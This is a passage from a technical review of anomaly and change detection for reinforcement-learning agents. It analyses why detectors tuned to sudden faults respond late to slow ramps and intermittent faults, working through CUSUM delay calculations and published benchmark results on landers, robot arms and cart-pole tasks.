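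Haider and colleagues tested three detectors. The first is a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures how far the current state is from the closest state in normal data. The second is a sequence model that predicts the next several observations from past ones, and the third is a dynamics model. When they labelled every step in an altered task as anomalous, the three performed almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

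Next they tested whether the alarm came early enough to prevent a drop. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from normal episodes. They replayed every episode that ended in a drop, switching off the policy and holding the arm still one step before the drop, then two, and so on, until the drop no longer happened. This gave the last moment at which an intervention would have worked, on average 10 to 20 steps before the drop. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came before that moment. The table lists the detectors in the order nearest-neighbour, sequence model, dynamics model.

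| Altered task | AUROC | Drops | Preventable drops | Drops detected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 83%, 94%, 98% |
| Heavy box | 0.76, 0.77, 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 10%, 13%, 43% |
| Sphere | 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 58%, 69%, 81% |
| Box near the edge | 0.83, 0.73, 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 92%, 67%, 75% |
| Sliding box | 0.95, 0.98, 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 18%, 32%, 29% |

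The disagreement is largest for the heavy box, where the three AUROCs are within 0.02 of each other, but the dynamics model gave a timely warning of 13 drops and the nearest-neighbour detector warned in time of only 3. A heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it, and only the dynamics model takes the arm's action into account. When the box starts near the edge, the unusual position is visible at once, and the nearest-neighbour detector does best.

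The low rates for the sliding box are partly an effect of the scoring. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of all 68 drops, but holding the arm still could not have prevented 41 of those at any point, so no detector could have scored above 40%. Of the 27 preventable drops, the sequence model warned of 22 in time and the dynamics model warned of 20.

Labels based on harm also change what counts as a false alarm. On average, each detector raised an alarm in more than 80% of the episodes that needed no intervention, and Haider and colleagues count these as false positives. The task had changed in those episodes, so the same alarms would be correct under the usual labels. An operator who wants to prevent accidents may find them a nuisance, but a maintenance engineer may want every one.

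All five of these changes were constant from the first step, so the experiment didn't test slow growth. The choice of label probably matters even more for a ramp, where the onset and the first harm can be far apart. An alarm 150 steps into a ramp may be early enough if the last chance to intervene comes at step 180, while an alarm 30 steps after a sudden failure is too late if that chance passed at step 15.

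The same backward search works for a ramp in a simulator, with two adjustments. The perturbation has to keep growing after the fallback takes over, as it would on a real machine. The fallback also has to suit the task, because a robot arm can often stop safely, but a lander falls if it switches off its engines. The share of drops or crashes detected in time should then be calculated over only the preventable ones.

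### A grid of speeds and sizes

One step change and one ramp are too few to show whether speed or size made the difference, so a small grid that varies both is better. The grid below uses the lander's physics fault, with sizes that correspond to σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and fits the 300-step detection period suggested for the onset procedure. Each entry gives the growth per step.

| Full size M | Step change | 50-step ramp | 100-step ramp | 200-step ramp |
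|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | All at once | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| 0.6 | All at once | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 1.2 | All at once | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Each row keeps the final size fixed and varies the speed, which shows how slower growth affects detection. Because sizes and ramp lengths both double, three of the ramps grow by 0.006 per step and differ only in where they stop. With the same seed and onset, those three flights are identical for the first 50 steps. If a detector catches the largest change and misses the smallest, it needed the perturbation to grow beyond 0.3.

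The right sizes depend on the agent, and a pilot with step changes is an easy way to find them. The smallest size should be one the detectors sometimes miss, and the largest should leave the agent running for most of the detection period. In Hong's tests, a one-legged robot with a drift of 0.05 per step fell over after 25 steps on average, before any detector fired, so a test at such speeds measures how fragile the agent is.

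With 100 pairs of seed and onset, the twelve cells require 1,200 perturbed flights but only 100 clean twins, because every cell can reuse the same twins. A step change of 0.8 is worth adding as a control for the largest, slowest ramp. It matches the ramp's average size over 300 steps, which is about 66% of the ramp's full size.

The last two faults are intermittent. Both have a size of 1.2 and are on half the time, one in spells of 5 steps and the other in spells of 50. Their average size is 0.6, so they can be compared with the step change of 0.6 already in the grid. If a detector catches the step change and the long spells but misses the short ones, the length of the spells explains the miss, because all three faults have the same average size.

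## Why a detector tuned on sudden changes reacts late to slow ones

To avoid many false alarms, a detector needs a minimum amount of evidence before it raises one. A step change supplies that evidence at a constant average rate from the first step. A ramp supplies almost none at the start, so even an ideal detector takes longer to catch it. Many detectors take longer still, because their designs suit changes that arrive at full size. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes*, Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues (2023) point out that the classical theory of change detection assumes a sudden switch from one fixed distribution to another, whereas the signal from approaching space debris or a growing epidemic keeps changing after it begins.

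### How fast the evidence builds up

In the simplest case to calculate, a detector's scores on clean flights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. After onset, the mean rises by an amount the detector's designer knows. The false-alarm rate α is one divided by the mean time to a false alarm.

Each score counts for or against a change. The standard measure is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the score is after the change than before it. For a step change that raises the mean by d, a score of x contributes

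(d·x − d²/2)/s²

With d = s = 1, a score of 1.2 adds 0.7 to the evidence and a score of 0.1 subtracts 0.4. On average, each step contributes −d²/(2s²) before onset and +d²/(2s²) after it.

If a detector waits until the evidence since some possible onset adds up to |ln α|, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/α. At that point the scores since the suspected onset are 1/α times more probable under a change than under normal conditions. Dividing the required total by the average gain per step gives the delay for a step change:

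delay ≈ 2s²|ln α|/d²

Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, state this result with an error term that stays within a fixed number of steps however rare false alarms become. No detector can do better to first order, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the value this formula gives cannot fall below 1 in the limit as false alarms become rarer.

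On a ramp of slope r, the mean has risen by r·u after u steps, so that step contributes r²u²/(2s²) on average. Because the size is squared, a perturbation at a tenth of its full size supplies only a hundredth of the evidence per step. The total after n steps is about r²n³/(6s²), and setting this equal to |ln α| gives

delay ≈ (6s²|ln α|/r²)^(1/3)

This calculation rests on a theorem by Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*. They define a growth function g(n), the average total evidence n steps after the change. They prove that the shortest achievable worst-case average delay is, to first order, the number of steps g takes to reach |ln α|, and they construct a detector that achieves it. The theorem requires the evidence to grow faster than the logarithm of time, which rules out changes that fade too quickly. Their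 examples are a mean that grows exponentially and one that decays back towards normal. A linear ramp also meets the conditions.

If s = 1 and there is one false alarm per 10,000 steps, |ln α| is 9.21 and a sudden change of 1 takes about 18 steps to detect. A ramp that reaches 1 in 200 steps has a slope of 0.005 and takes about 130 steps to detect. A ramp that reaches 1 in 2,000 steps takes about 605.

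Making the ramp ten times slower multiplies the delay by only 4.6. The perturbation has reached 0.65 when the matched detector responds to the faster ramp, but only 0.30 when it responds to the slower one. If harm depends on the size of the perturbation rather than on how long it has lasted, the later alarm is more useful.

The delay is longer if the score responds weakly to small perturbations. For example, the squared prediction error grows quadratically when the perturbation grows linearly. If the mean score rises this way and reaches 1 after 200 steps, the evidence grows with the fifth power of time and the delay is about 171 steps instead of 130.

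A detector matched to a ramp also needs a longer memory. One running total is enough for a step change, but when a change grows, the most likely onset can move backwards as new scores arrive. Liang and colleagues show this with scores of 1, 0 and 10. After the second score, the best guess is step 2, but the large third score makes step 1 the better guess. The detector therefore has to keep the recent scores themselves. The theorem requires the window of stored scores to be longer than the expected delay, so it must exceed 605 steps for the slower ramp here. A window of 50 steps would discard most of the evidence before enough had accumulated to detect the change.

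### What a CUSUM subtracts at every step

CUSUM is the usual way to accumulate evidence of a step change. In the form that Mittag and colleagues include in their benchmark, with the normal mean already subtracted from the score, the running sum is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

where k is an allowance that keeps the sum near zero in normal operation. A CUSUM tuned to a step of size d has k = d/2. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common choice, which tunes the detector to a step of one standard deviation. The loss of slow changes can even be deliberate. *Event Correlation and Forecasting over Multivariate Streaming Sensor Data* (2018) describes the allowance as a way to avoid detecting slow drifts.

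With k = 0.5, the average score has to exceed 0.5 before the sum can rise steadily. The faster ramp reaches that level at step 100. Without noise, the sum then takes another 61 steps to reach the alarm threshold of 9.21, so the alarm comes at about step 161. The slower ramp takes 1,000 steps to reach 0.5 and sets off the alarm at about step 1,190.

| Change | Delay of a matched detector | Size at that point | Delay of a CUSUM tuned to a step of 1, ignoring noise | Size at that point |
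|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 | 18 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Ramp to 1 in 200 steps | 130 | 0.65 | 161 | 0.80 |
| Ramp to 1 in 2,000 steps | 605 | 0.30 | 1,190 | 0.60 |

A ramp that levels off below 0.5 never gives this CUSUM a positive average gain. In *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, Han and Tsung (2005) worked out the detection delay for scores with standard deviation 1 whose mean changes over time and then settles. If the mean settles above d/2, the delay is roughly the threshold divided by the excess over d/2. If it settles below d/2, the delay grows exponentially with the threshold, so raising the threshold to make false alarms rarer greatly lengthens the delay.

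Detectors that do not assume normally distributed scores can also miss changes below a certain size. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) replaces the likelihood ratio with a distance between new data and stored normal data. The algorithm subtracts a constant δ from an estimate of the squared distance, so it reliably detects only changes larger than √δ. In a simulation in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024), a detector built on the wrong distributions had a very long delay because the average update to its running score was negative even after the change.

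Noise makes this limit less strict, because a run of high scores can push the sum over the threshold while the average is still below the allowance. JMP, a maker of statistical software, lists average delays for a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. It takes 10.4 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 139 steps to detect a shift a quarter of that size. With no shift, it raises a false alarm every 465 steps on average, so alarms are only about three times as frequent under the smaller shift.

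Noise makes an even larger difference on a long ramp. Knoth's documentation for *xDcusum.arl*, a function that calculates CUSUM delays under drift, reproduces average delays that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009. All three of their detectors average about 1,730 steps between false alarms.

| Slope per step | CUSUM tuned to 0.5 | CUSUM tuned to 1 | CUSUM tuned to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 |
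| 0.005 | 86.6 | 98.6 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 6.60 | 5.54 | 5.17 |

For the middle detector, whose threshold is 5.62, the noise-free calculation gives delays of about 147 steps at a slope of 0.005 and 1,150 at 0.0005. The published averages are 98.6 and 412 steps, even shorter than the 121 and 564 that the matched-detector formula gives at this false-alarm rate. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the limit of very rare false alarms. At ordinary false-alarm rates, a threshold of |ln α| is higher than necessary, and chance runs of noise trigger many alarms sooner.

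The formulas are therefore better for comparing changes than for predicting the delay of a particular detector. The published delay is 4.2 times as long on the slower slope as on the faster one, close to the 4.6 from the matched formula and far from the 7.8 from the noise-free CUSUM calculation. Tuning also matters less than in the noise-free calculation. On the slower ramp, tuning to a step of 1 instead of 0.5 lengthens the delay by 19%. Most of the delay occurs because there is little evidence early in the ramp, whatever the allowance. A stricter false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold, which increases the delay that poor tuning adds.

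### Four other ways to miss a slow change

A CUSUM at least adds up evidence across steps, whereas many detectors for trained agents compare each score with a threshold without using earlier scores. In their first benchmark, Mittag and colleagues' dynamics-model detector raises an alarm if a single step's prediction error reaches the largest error on held-out clean data. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls this loss of past observations "information loss".

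For independent normal scores, one false alarm per 10,000 steps requires a per-step threshold of 3.72 standard deviations. After a step change of 1 standard deviation, a score exceeds that threshold about once in 305 steps, while a detector that accumulates evidence has a delay of 18 steps. On the 200-step ramp, the per-step detector has only an 18% chance of raising an alarm by the end of the ramp. Per-step thresholds work best on large, sudden changes. In JMP's figures, such a detector takes 2 steps to catch a shift of three standard deviations and the CUSUM takes 2.57, while for a shift of one standard deviation the delays are 44 and 10.4. An experimenter who tests only large step changes could therefore reasonably conclude that accumulating evidence isn't worthwhile.

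Another design compares the average score in a recent window with that in an earlier one. If the windows start W steps apart, a ramp of slope r changes the average by only rW between them, however large the perturbation has become. With adjacent windows of 50 steps, the difference is 0.25 on the faster ramp and 0.025 on the slower one. The noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the slower ramp's effect is too small to distinguish from noise. A step change of 1 produces a difference of 1, five times that standard deviation. Once both windows lie beyond the end of a ramp, the difference returns to zero, and the detector can no longer pick up the fault even though it is now at full size.

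A detector can also miss a slow change when its reference moves. A common rule shifts the reference at each step by a fraction w of the gap between the new score and the old reference. On a ramp, each step adds r to the gap and the update removes a fraction w of it, so the gap levels off at r/w. With w = 0.01, that level is 0.5 on the faster ramp, which equals the allowance of a CUSUM tuned to a step of 1. The gap reaches only 0.43 before the ramp ends at step 200, and then it shrinks. On the slower ramp it never exceeds 0.05. Because the gap stays below the allowance on both ramps, the CUSUM never fires, apart from alarms due to noise. It still catches a step change of 1 in about 24 steps, nearly as fast as with a frozen reference, so a test with only sudden changes would not reveal the problem.

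Some systems update the reference only when a set condition is met. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a monitor that resets its baseline to the mean of recent prediction errors once it detects a large enough shift in those errors that lasts long enough. The reset is meant to keep the motor model accurate as normal conditions change, but if a slow fault produces the same kind of shift, the reset absorbs it into the baseline too.

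The last mechanism affects detectors that score one-step prediction errors. Suppose an altimeter's error grows by 0.005 per step. The dynamics model predicts the next altitude from the current reading, which already contains nearly all of the error. The prediction error therefore includes only the newest 0.005, even when the altimeter is off by 1. A sudden altimeter error of 1 is only a little easier to detect, because it appears in full at onset but is absent from later prediction errors.

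Han and Tsung describe a milder version of this problem in industrial data. When successive measurements are correlated, engineers often fit a time-series model and monitor its one-step prediction errors. In some such processes, a constant shift in the measurements causes a spike in the errors, followed by a much smaller lasting change. For example, if the model predicts that 95% of any deviation will carry over to the next step, a constant shift of 1 in the measurements changes the error by 1 at first, but by only 0.05 after that.

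The table shows the largest average shift that each comparison exposes to the detector.

| Comparison | Step of 1 | Ramp to 1 in 200 steps | Ramp to 1 in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Windows 50 steps apart | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Reference updated with w = 0.01 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| One-step error, drifting altimeter | 1, for one step | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The last row needs two qualifications. First, an accurate model's errors vary much less than the raw readings do. If their standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 1, the faster drift would shift the errors by half a standard deviation, which a CUSUM could detect. Second, the problem depends on the kind of fault. In the lander benchmark's physics fault, which multiplies every change in the craft's state, the one-step error is proportional to the perturbation's current size, so it grows during the ramp.

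### Faults that come and go

A detector can miss an intermittent fault even at the fault's full size, because evidence builds up only while the fault is active. A CUSUM tuned to a jump of 1 gains an average of 0.5 per time step while a fault of size 1 is active and loses 0.5 per time step while it is not. If the fault is active less than half the time, the losses outweigh the gains. A single burst can still set off the alarm, but it has to last about 18 time steps.

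If a fault is on for 3 steps and off for 7, then, ignoring noise, the sum climbs to 1.5 during each burst and returns to zero before the next. After 10,000 steps, 3,000 of them faulty, the sum has never exceeded 1.5. A detector that added up only the faulty steps would have reached the required 9.21 within the first 70 steps. With 5 steps on and 5 off, the sum still peaks at only 2.5 in every cycle, but with 50 on and 50 off, the alarm comes during the first burst.

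Averaging over a longer window makes smaller permanent faults detectable, but *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* (2020) finds that a window longer than an intermittent fault's active spell can make that fault harder to detect. A five-step burst of size 1 raises the average of a five-step window by 1, or 2.2 times the noise in that average. The same burst raises the average of a 50-step window by 0.1, or 0.7 times the noise in that average.

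Average delay is also a doubtful measure when a fault may disappear before anyone can act on it. In *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022) distinguish changes that are still worth detecting after they end, such as water contamination, from threats that must be detected within a set time. For threats, they count a late alarm as a miss and try to maximize the probability of detection within that time.

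### When the scores are not independent

All of these figures depend on the scores being independent. Scores from a real flight are usually correlated, since an unusual position at one step tends to remain unusual at the next. Each new score therefore adds less information. If half of each deviation carries over to the next step and the overall variance stays the same, the delay in detecting a step change roughly triples, from 18 steps to about 55. On the faster ramp, the delay rises from 130 steps to about 188, a smaller proportional increase because the perturbation keeps growing before it is detected.

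Correlation also affects the meaning of α. A threshold calculated for independent scores can produce far more false alarms than intended when high scores come in runs. A long mean time to a false alarm also no longer guarantees that one is unlikely in any given period. Sokolov and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm in the next m steps, given that none has occurred so far. Limiting that chance to 1% over any 500 steps guarantees a mean time of at least 49,501 steps, but the reverse doesn't hold, because a detector could stay silent for 50,000 steps and then almost certainly raise a false alarm in the next 500.

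In theory, it matters less whether the slope is known. Liang and colleagues prove that a detector which tries every growth rate in a limited range has the same first-order delay as one that knows the true rate. In their simulations with exponential growth, a detector that tried 50 rates performed almost as well as one given the correct rate. They also ran this kind of detector on daily COVID-19 case counts from three US areas, starting in mid-June 2021 when cases were flat, and it gave a clear signal of a new wave in late July. The detector still has to try a curve close to the real one, however, and a controlled machine can produce a curve that looks nothing like the fault.

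### When a controller hides the fault

Under feedback control, the size of the score may not reflect the size of the fault. For example, if a thermostat's sensor starts to read one degree too high, the controller cools the room until the reading returns to the target, which leaves the room one degree too cold.

If the controller removes a tenth of the remaining error in the reading at each step, a sudden sensor error of 1 appears in the reading as 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If the reading is the score, with a standard deviation of 1, the total evidence approaches 2.6 and never reaches the required 9.21. With a drift of 0.005 per step, the error in the reading settles at 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, by the same arithmetic as for an updated reference, and a 200-step ramp supplies total evidence of about 0.24. Because of the controller's corrections, a detector that uses only this sensor misses both faults,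 and the slow fault produces less evidence than the sudden one.

*BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) describes this effect in heating and cooling systems. In an earlier simulation cited in the paper, a temperature sensor that read 2 °C too high looked normal, and the anomaly appeared in the position of the cooling valve. The paper's own detector predicts each temperature from the other sensors and control signals. It separated faulty from normal operation with an AUROC above 0.99 in every sensor-fault scenario tested, so the sensor readings and control signals together still contained evidence of the fault. The sensor errors in those tests were constant, so the results do not show how early the method would detect a growing one.

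The controller can also change how a fault's effect on the output varies over time. Han and Tsung note that a constant shift inside a feedback-controlled process produces a time-varying shift in the output, and that how it varies depends on the controller. For small intermittent faults, *Detection of Intermittent Faults Based on an Optimally Weighted Moving Average* (2020) describes a short transient followed by a new steady state, then another transient when the fault stops. An experimenter who switches a fault abruptly on and off may therefore be giving the detector a series of brief spikes. *Fault Identification for a Closed-Loop Control System* also states that control signals can mask small or early-stage faults.

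A trained policy is also a controller, but its responses are less predictable than a thermostat's. It might compensate for a weakening engine by firing more often, in which case the craft's position and speed may stay close to normal while the pattern of actions changes. If it compensates badly, the craft strays further from its usual path and the score may grow faster than the perturbation. The delay formulas apply to the mean score, so the experimenter has to measure how that mean changes after onset rather than assume it follows the ramp.

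Compensation also has limits. *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* points out that the effects of gradual wear can go unnoticed while a controller maintains its equilibrium, until instability is imminent. Suppose a policy can offset the faster ramp completely up to a size of 0.8 and then loses control. The scores stay normal for 160 steps while the fault grows, then jump. A detector tuned to sudden changes may raise an alarm within a few steps of the jump, but by then the policy can no longer offset the fault.

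## What tests on reinforcement-learning agents found

Very few experiments have introduced the same fault to a trained agent at different speeds. The clearest case is the lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, which includes one physics fault as both a sudden change and a 200-step ramp. Other studies compare a slow fault with different sudden ones, vary only the size of a sudden fault, or vary speed and size together.

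### One fault at two speeds

The benchmark covers one task and one policy, and each result is an average over twenty flights. Two of its eight detectors matter most for this comparison. The dynamics-model detector uses several networks, each making several predictions of the next state. Its score is the smallest of their prediction errors, so a step scores high only if every prediction had a large error. The time-series detector summarises a rolling window of recent steps with statistics such as means, variances and slopes, and scores how unusual that summary is.

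| Detector | Measure | Step change | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | AUROC | 0.927 | 0.869 |
| Dynamics model | False positives at 95% detection | 17.0% | 48.7% |
| Dynamics model | Average delay (steps) | 297.3 | 326.1 |
| Time series | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.799 |
| Time series | Average delay (steps) | 26.9 | 81.3 |

On both faults, the dynamics-model detector had the highest AUROC of the eight and the time-series detector had the shortest delay. To measure false positives, Mittag and colleagues lowered the threshold until the detector caught 95% of the perturbed steps, then counted how many clean steps from the same part of the flight also exceeded it. A detector that couldn't distinguish perturbed steps from clean ones would flag about 95% of the clean steps.

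Both detectors did worse on the ramp, but the dynamics-model detector raised almost no alarms on the step change either. A miss counts as 334 steps, so its average of 326.1 on the ramp could mean one alarm 176 steps after onset and nineteen misses, or a larger number of very late alarms. Its average of 297.3 on the step change means it raised alarms in at least three of the twenty flights.

This suggests that the problem was the threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score on held-out clean data. One badly predicted moment in that data, such as a hard touchdown, can set the threshold too high for any score in the rest of the test to reach. The scores did separate the step change from clean flight well, since a lower threshold would have flagged 95% of the perturbed steps and 17% of the clean ones. That is still far too many false alarms for a real machine, but there is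 a wide range of thresholds between the two.

The time-series detector's short delays need a different check, because a detector with frequent false alarms also appears to react quickly. The published averages imply a delay of 224.7 steps on the action-dependent physics fault, where the detector's AUROC was 0.489, no better than chance. It therefore takes roughly 225 steps to fire by accident, and on that basis its 81.3-step delay on the ramp is a real response. The result for lagged observations fits less well, because the detector fired after 72.6 steps with an AUROC of only 0.533. The readings jump back in time when that fault begins, which could trigger an early alarm without affecting the later scores much.

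The time-series detector therefore took three times as long to respond to the ramp. The formula for a matched detector predicts that a 27-step delay on an abrupt change would grow to about 148 steps on a 200-step ramp, so the actual slowdown was smaller than predicted. Chance alarms may account for some of the difference, and the fault's effects on the flight may also build up faster than the fault itself.

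### How much of the gap is due to size

Mittag and colleagues ran the dynamics-model detector on the step change at five severities, so we can roughly estimate how much of the ramp's lower AUROC comes from its smaller average size. They also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged steps that were perturbed. AUPRC depends more than AUROC on which steps get the highest scores.

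| Fault | AUROC | AUPRC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step change, severity 0.1 | 0.608 | 0.570 | 69.5% |
| Step change, severity 0.2 | 0.714 | 0.644 | 56.4% |
| Step change, severity 0.4 | 0.826 | 0.755 | 39.7% |
| Step change, severity 0.6 | 0.882 | 0.822 | 28.7% |
| Step change, severity 0.8 | 0.927 | 0.883 | 17.0% |
| Ramp | 0.869 | 0.836 | 48.7% |

The results at severity 0.8 are identical to the benchmark's main results for the step change, so the step change evidently used that severity. Mittag and colleagues do not state the ramp's severity. The following estimate assumes 0.8 for both. It is an approximate calculation from their published figures, not a result they report.

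The ramp averages about 70% of its full size after onset, equivalent to a step change of severity 0.56. Interpolating between the rows for 0.4 and 0.6 gives a step change of that severity an AUROC of about 0.87 and a false-positive rate of about 31%. The ramp's AUROC was 0.869, so its smaller average size could explain the whole drop. A finer estimate, which averages the AUROCs for the ramp's size at each time step, gives 0.84. This is below the ramp's actual AUROC, so slowness isn't needed to explain the drop under this estimate either.

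The false positive rate is 49% for the ramp and 31% for the step change of the same average size, probably because the ramp starts weakly. It spends its first 50 steps below a quarter of its full size. Catching 95% of the 334 perturbed steps means missing no more than 16, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch at least 34 of those first 50. A threshold that low also flags many clean steps.

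The ramp is as hard to detect as a constant fault of severity 0.55 when measured by AUROC, 0.65 by AUPRC and 0.29 by false positives. It contains both very weak and very strong steps, and the three measures weight these differently. An experimenter could therefore make the ramp look like a moderate or severe problem by choosing which measure to report.

The conclusion about AUROC depends on the assumed severity. If the ramp had a severity of 1, the matched step change would score about 0.90, leaving a gap of roughly 0.035 unexplained. If it had a severity of 0.6, the matched step change would score 0.83, and the ramp would be the easier fault to detect. With twenty flights per fault, gaps of a few hundredths may also be due to chance.

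### CUSUM and the faults that come and go

CUSUM was neither the most accurate nor the fastest detector on the ramp, although Mittag and colleagues had expected the ramp to suit it because a growing fault produces a lasting deviation that CUSUM can add up. Across all nine faults, it had the lowest average AUROC of the eight detectors (0.495) and the highest average false-positive rate at 95% detection (81%).

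This is weak evidence against accumulating scores in general. A CUSUM's performance depends on the scores it adds up, and the benchmark did not add up the errors of its best detector, the dynamics model. AUROC is also a poor way to evaluate a running total. If the total rises early in a clean flight and stays high, one brief deviation gives hundreds of clean steps high scores.

The three intermittent faults gave very different results. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each.

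| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Its average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor dropout | Time series | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Stuck engine | State density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Action-dependent physics | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

Sensor dropout was easy to detect, but at most severity levels at least one reading is wrong on nearly every step. The result is therefore weak evidence about how easy it is to detect faults with long gaps between wrong readings.

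For the stuck engine, the best detector scores how rare the current state is in clean flights and ignores the action. It detects the fault only indirectly, through the unusual positions and speeds that the stuck engine causes. As with the ramp, AUROC is high but there are many false positives, probably for a similar reason. The craft takes time to drift off course, so the first steps after the sudden fault still look normal.

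Because the dynamics model takes the action into account, Mittag and colleagues expected it to receive a clear signal from the action-dependent fault whenever the main engine fired. It ranked first, but its AUROC was only 0.636 and it never raised an alarm. The low AUROC is partly due to the labels, which count every step after onset as perturbed, including those when the engine was off. Suppose the detector responded only when the main engine fired, and then as strongly as it did to the step change. An AUROC of 0.636 would then mean that the engine fired on about 32% of steps. CUSUM had the shortest delay on this fault, 145.9 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, so its alarms were probably accidental.

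### Predicting further ahead

An older experiment suggests that a prediction-error detector can be adjusted for slow faults. Danesh and Fern used seven simulated tasks, with 10,000 normal training runs per task and 1,000 perturbed runs per fault. Their main detector predicts each sensor reading from past readings. They tested it predicting 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead, and used the average distance between the predictions and the actual reading as the score.

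With one-step predictions, sensor drift had a much lower AUROC than the other sensor faults, but longer prediction horizons raised it significantly. Sudden sensor faults, by contrast, were usually easiest to detect with one-step predictions, and detection of a sensor that dropped to zero became much worse at longer horizons. Danesh and Fern attribute this partly to longer predictions spreading the score over time.

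The drifting altimeter shows why longer horizons help with drift. Its one-step prediction error includes only the latest 0.005 of drift, but a ten-step prediction starts from readings that are ten steps old, so its error includes about 0.05. The model's ordinary errors also grow as it predicts further ahead, so a longer horizon helps only if the drift adds up faster than those errors do.

Averaging over fault types hides this trade-off. On the lander, the average AUROC over all faults was 0.860 one step ahead and 0.841 ten steps ahead, which alone would favor the shorter horizon. Longer horizons also delayed detection by roughly their own length. A delay of twenty steps matters a great deal when an engine jams, but much less when a fault takes hundreds of steps to develop.

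Danesh and Fern show the results for individual faults only in a chart, and their summary figures are not quite consistent with it. For the lander, they list an average AUROC of 1.00 over the sensor faults at one step, which would be impossible if drift did much worse than the other sensor faults. That average may leave drift out. If so, the other published averages imply an AUROC of about 0.61 for drift on the lander and between 0.62 and 0.79 on five other tasks. But the same calculation gives an impossible 1.12 for the seventh task, a two-legged walker, so these estimates are rough guesses at best.

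The study reports no separate delay for drift. Its average delays are about five steps, but its false-alarm rates are high. In the pole-balancing task, the main detector took 5.06 steps on average to detect sensor faults and raised false alarms on 17% of normal steps. A detector that fired at random on 17% of steps would also take about five steps.

Modelling the state further ahead can also help detect constant faults. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) changed the physics or disturbed the actions for whole episodes. Their detector was more accurate when it modelled the state two steps ahead, but it took more steps to respond. They suggest the longer interval for systems whose state barely changes from one step to the next.

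### Minor faults as a stand-in for the start of a ramp

Nasvytis and colleagues compared minor and severe versions of the same sudden faults, but did not test gradual ones. They used two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simulated robot arm called Reacher, with five faults in each: scaled actions, noisy actions, offset actions, a changed body mass and an outside force.

Nasvytis and colleagues used two detectors, a dynamics model and DEXTER. DEXTER extracts hundreds of statistics from each ten-step window and measures how easily random decision trees can separate them from normal data. To measure detection delays, the researchers fed each detector's scores into a CUSUM test with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. The table shows their results averaged over the five faults, with a miss counted as a delay of about 200 steps.

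| Task | Detector | AUROC, minor | AUROC, severe | Delay, minor | Delay, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Dynamics model | 0.65 | 0.96 | 142 | 2 |
| Pole on a cart | DEXTER | 0.75 | 0.62 | 45 | 85 |
| Reacher | Dynamics model | 0.64 | 0.89 | 200 | 169 |
| Reacher | DEXTER | 0.73 | 0.68 | 50 | 71 |

The dynamics model did well on severe faults and poorly on minor ones, and DEXTER mostly did the reverse. But the dynamics model had the higher AUROC on minor action offsets in the cart task (0.82 against 0.76), and DEXTER had the higher AUROC on severe changes in Reacher's body mass (0.73 against 0.56).

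A ramp that ends at a severe fault passes through every smaller size first, so its early steps resemble a minor fault. If the ramp is slow enough, the fault can stay minor for most of the run. These results therefore suggest that a dynamics model would detect the fault poorly early in a ramp and better later. The lander results are consistent with this, since the same kind of detector had an AUROC of 0.608 at severity 0.1 and 0.927 at 0.8.

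It is less clear that a time-series detector would solve the problem. On the lander, replacing the abrupt change with a gradual one lowered the time-series detector's AUROC by 0.100 and the dynamics model's by 0.058. DEXTER, a different detector, does worse on severe faults, which is hard to explain. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to its need for a longer stretch of data. That could be right for the cart, where a severe fault may topple the pole and end the episode. It seems not to fit the robot arm, which has nothing to topple, and where the detector's window contains only perturbed data ten steps after onset.

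The lander's threshold problem also occurred in Reacher. Under a severe outside force, the dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average delay of 200.8 steps, which means it essentially never fired. This detector did accumulate its scores, so accumulation alone does not fix a threshold that is too high.

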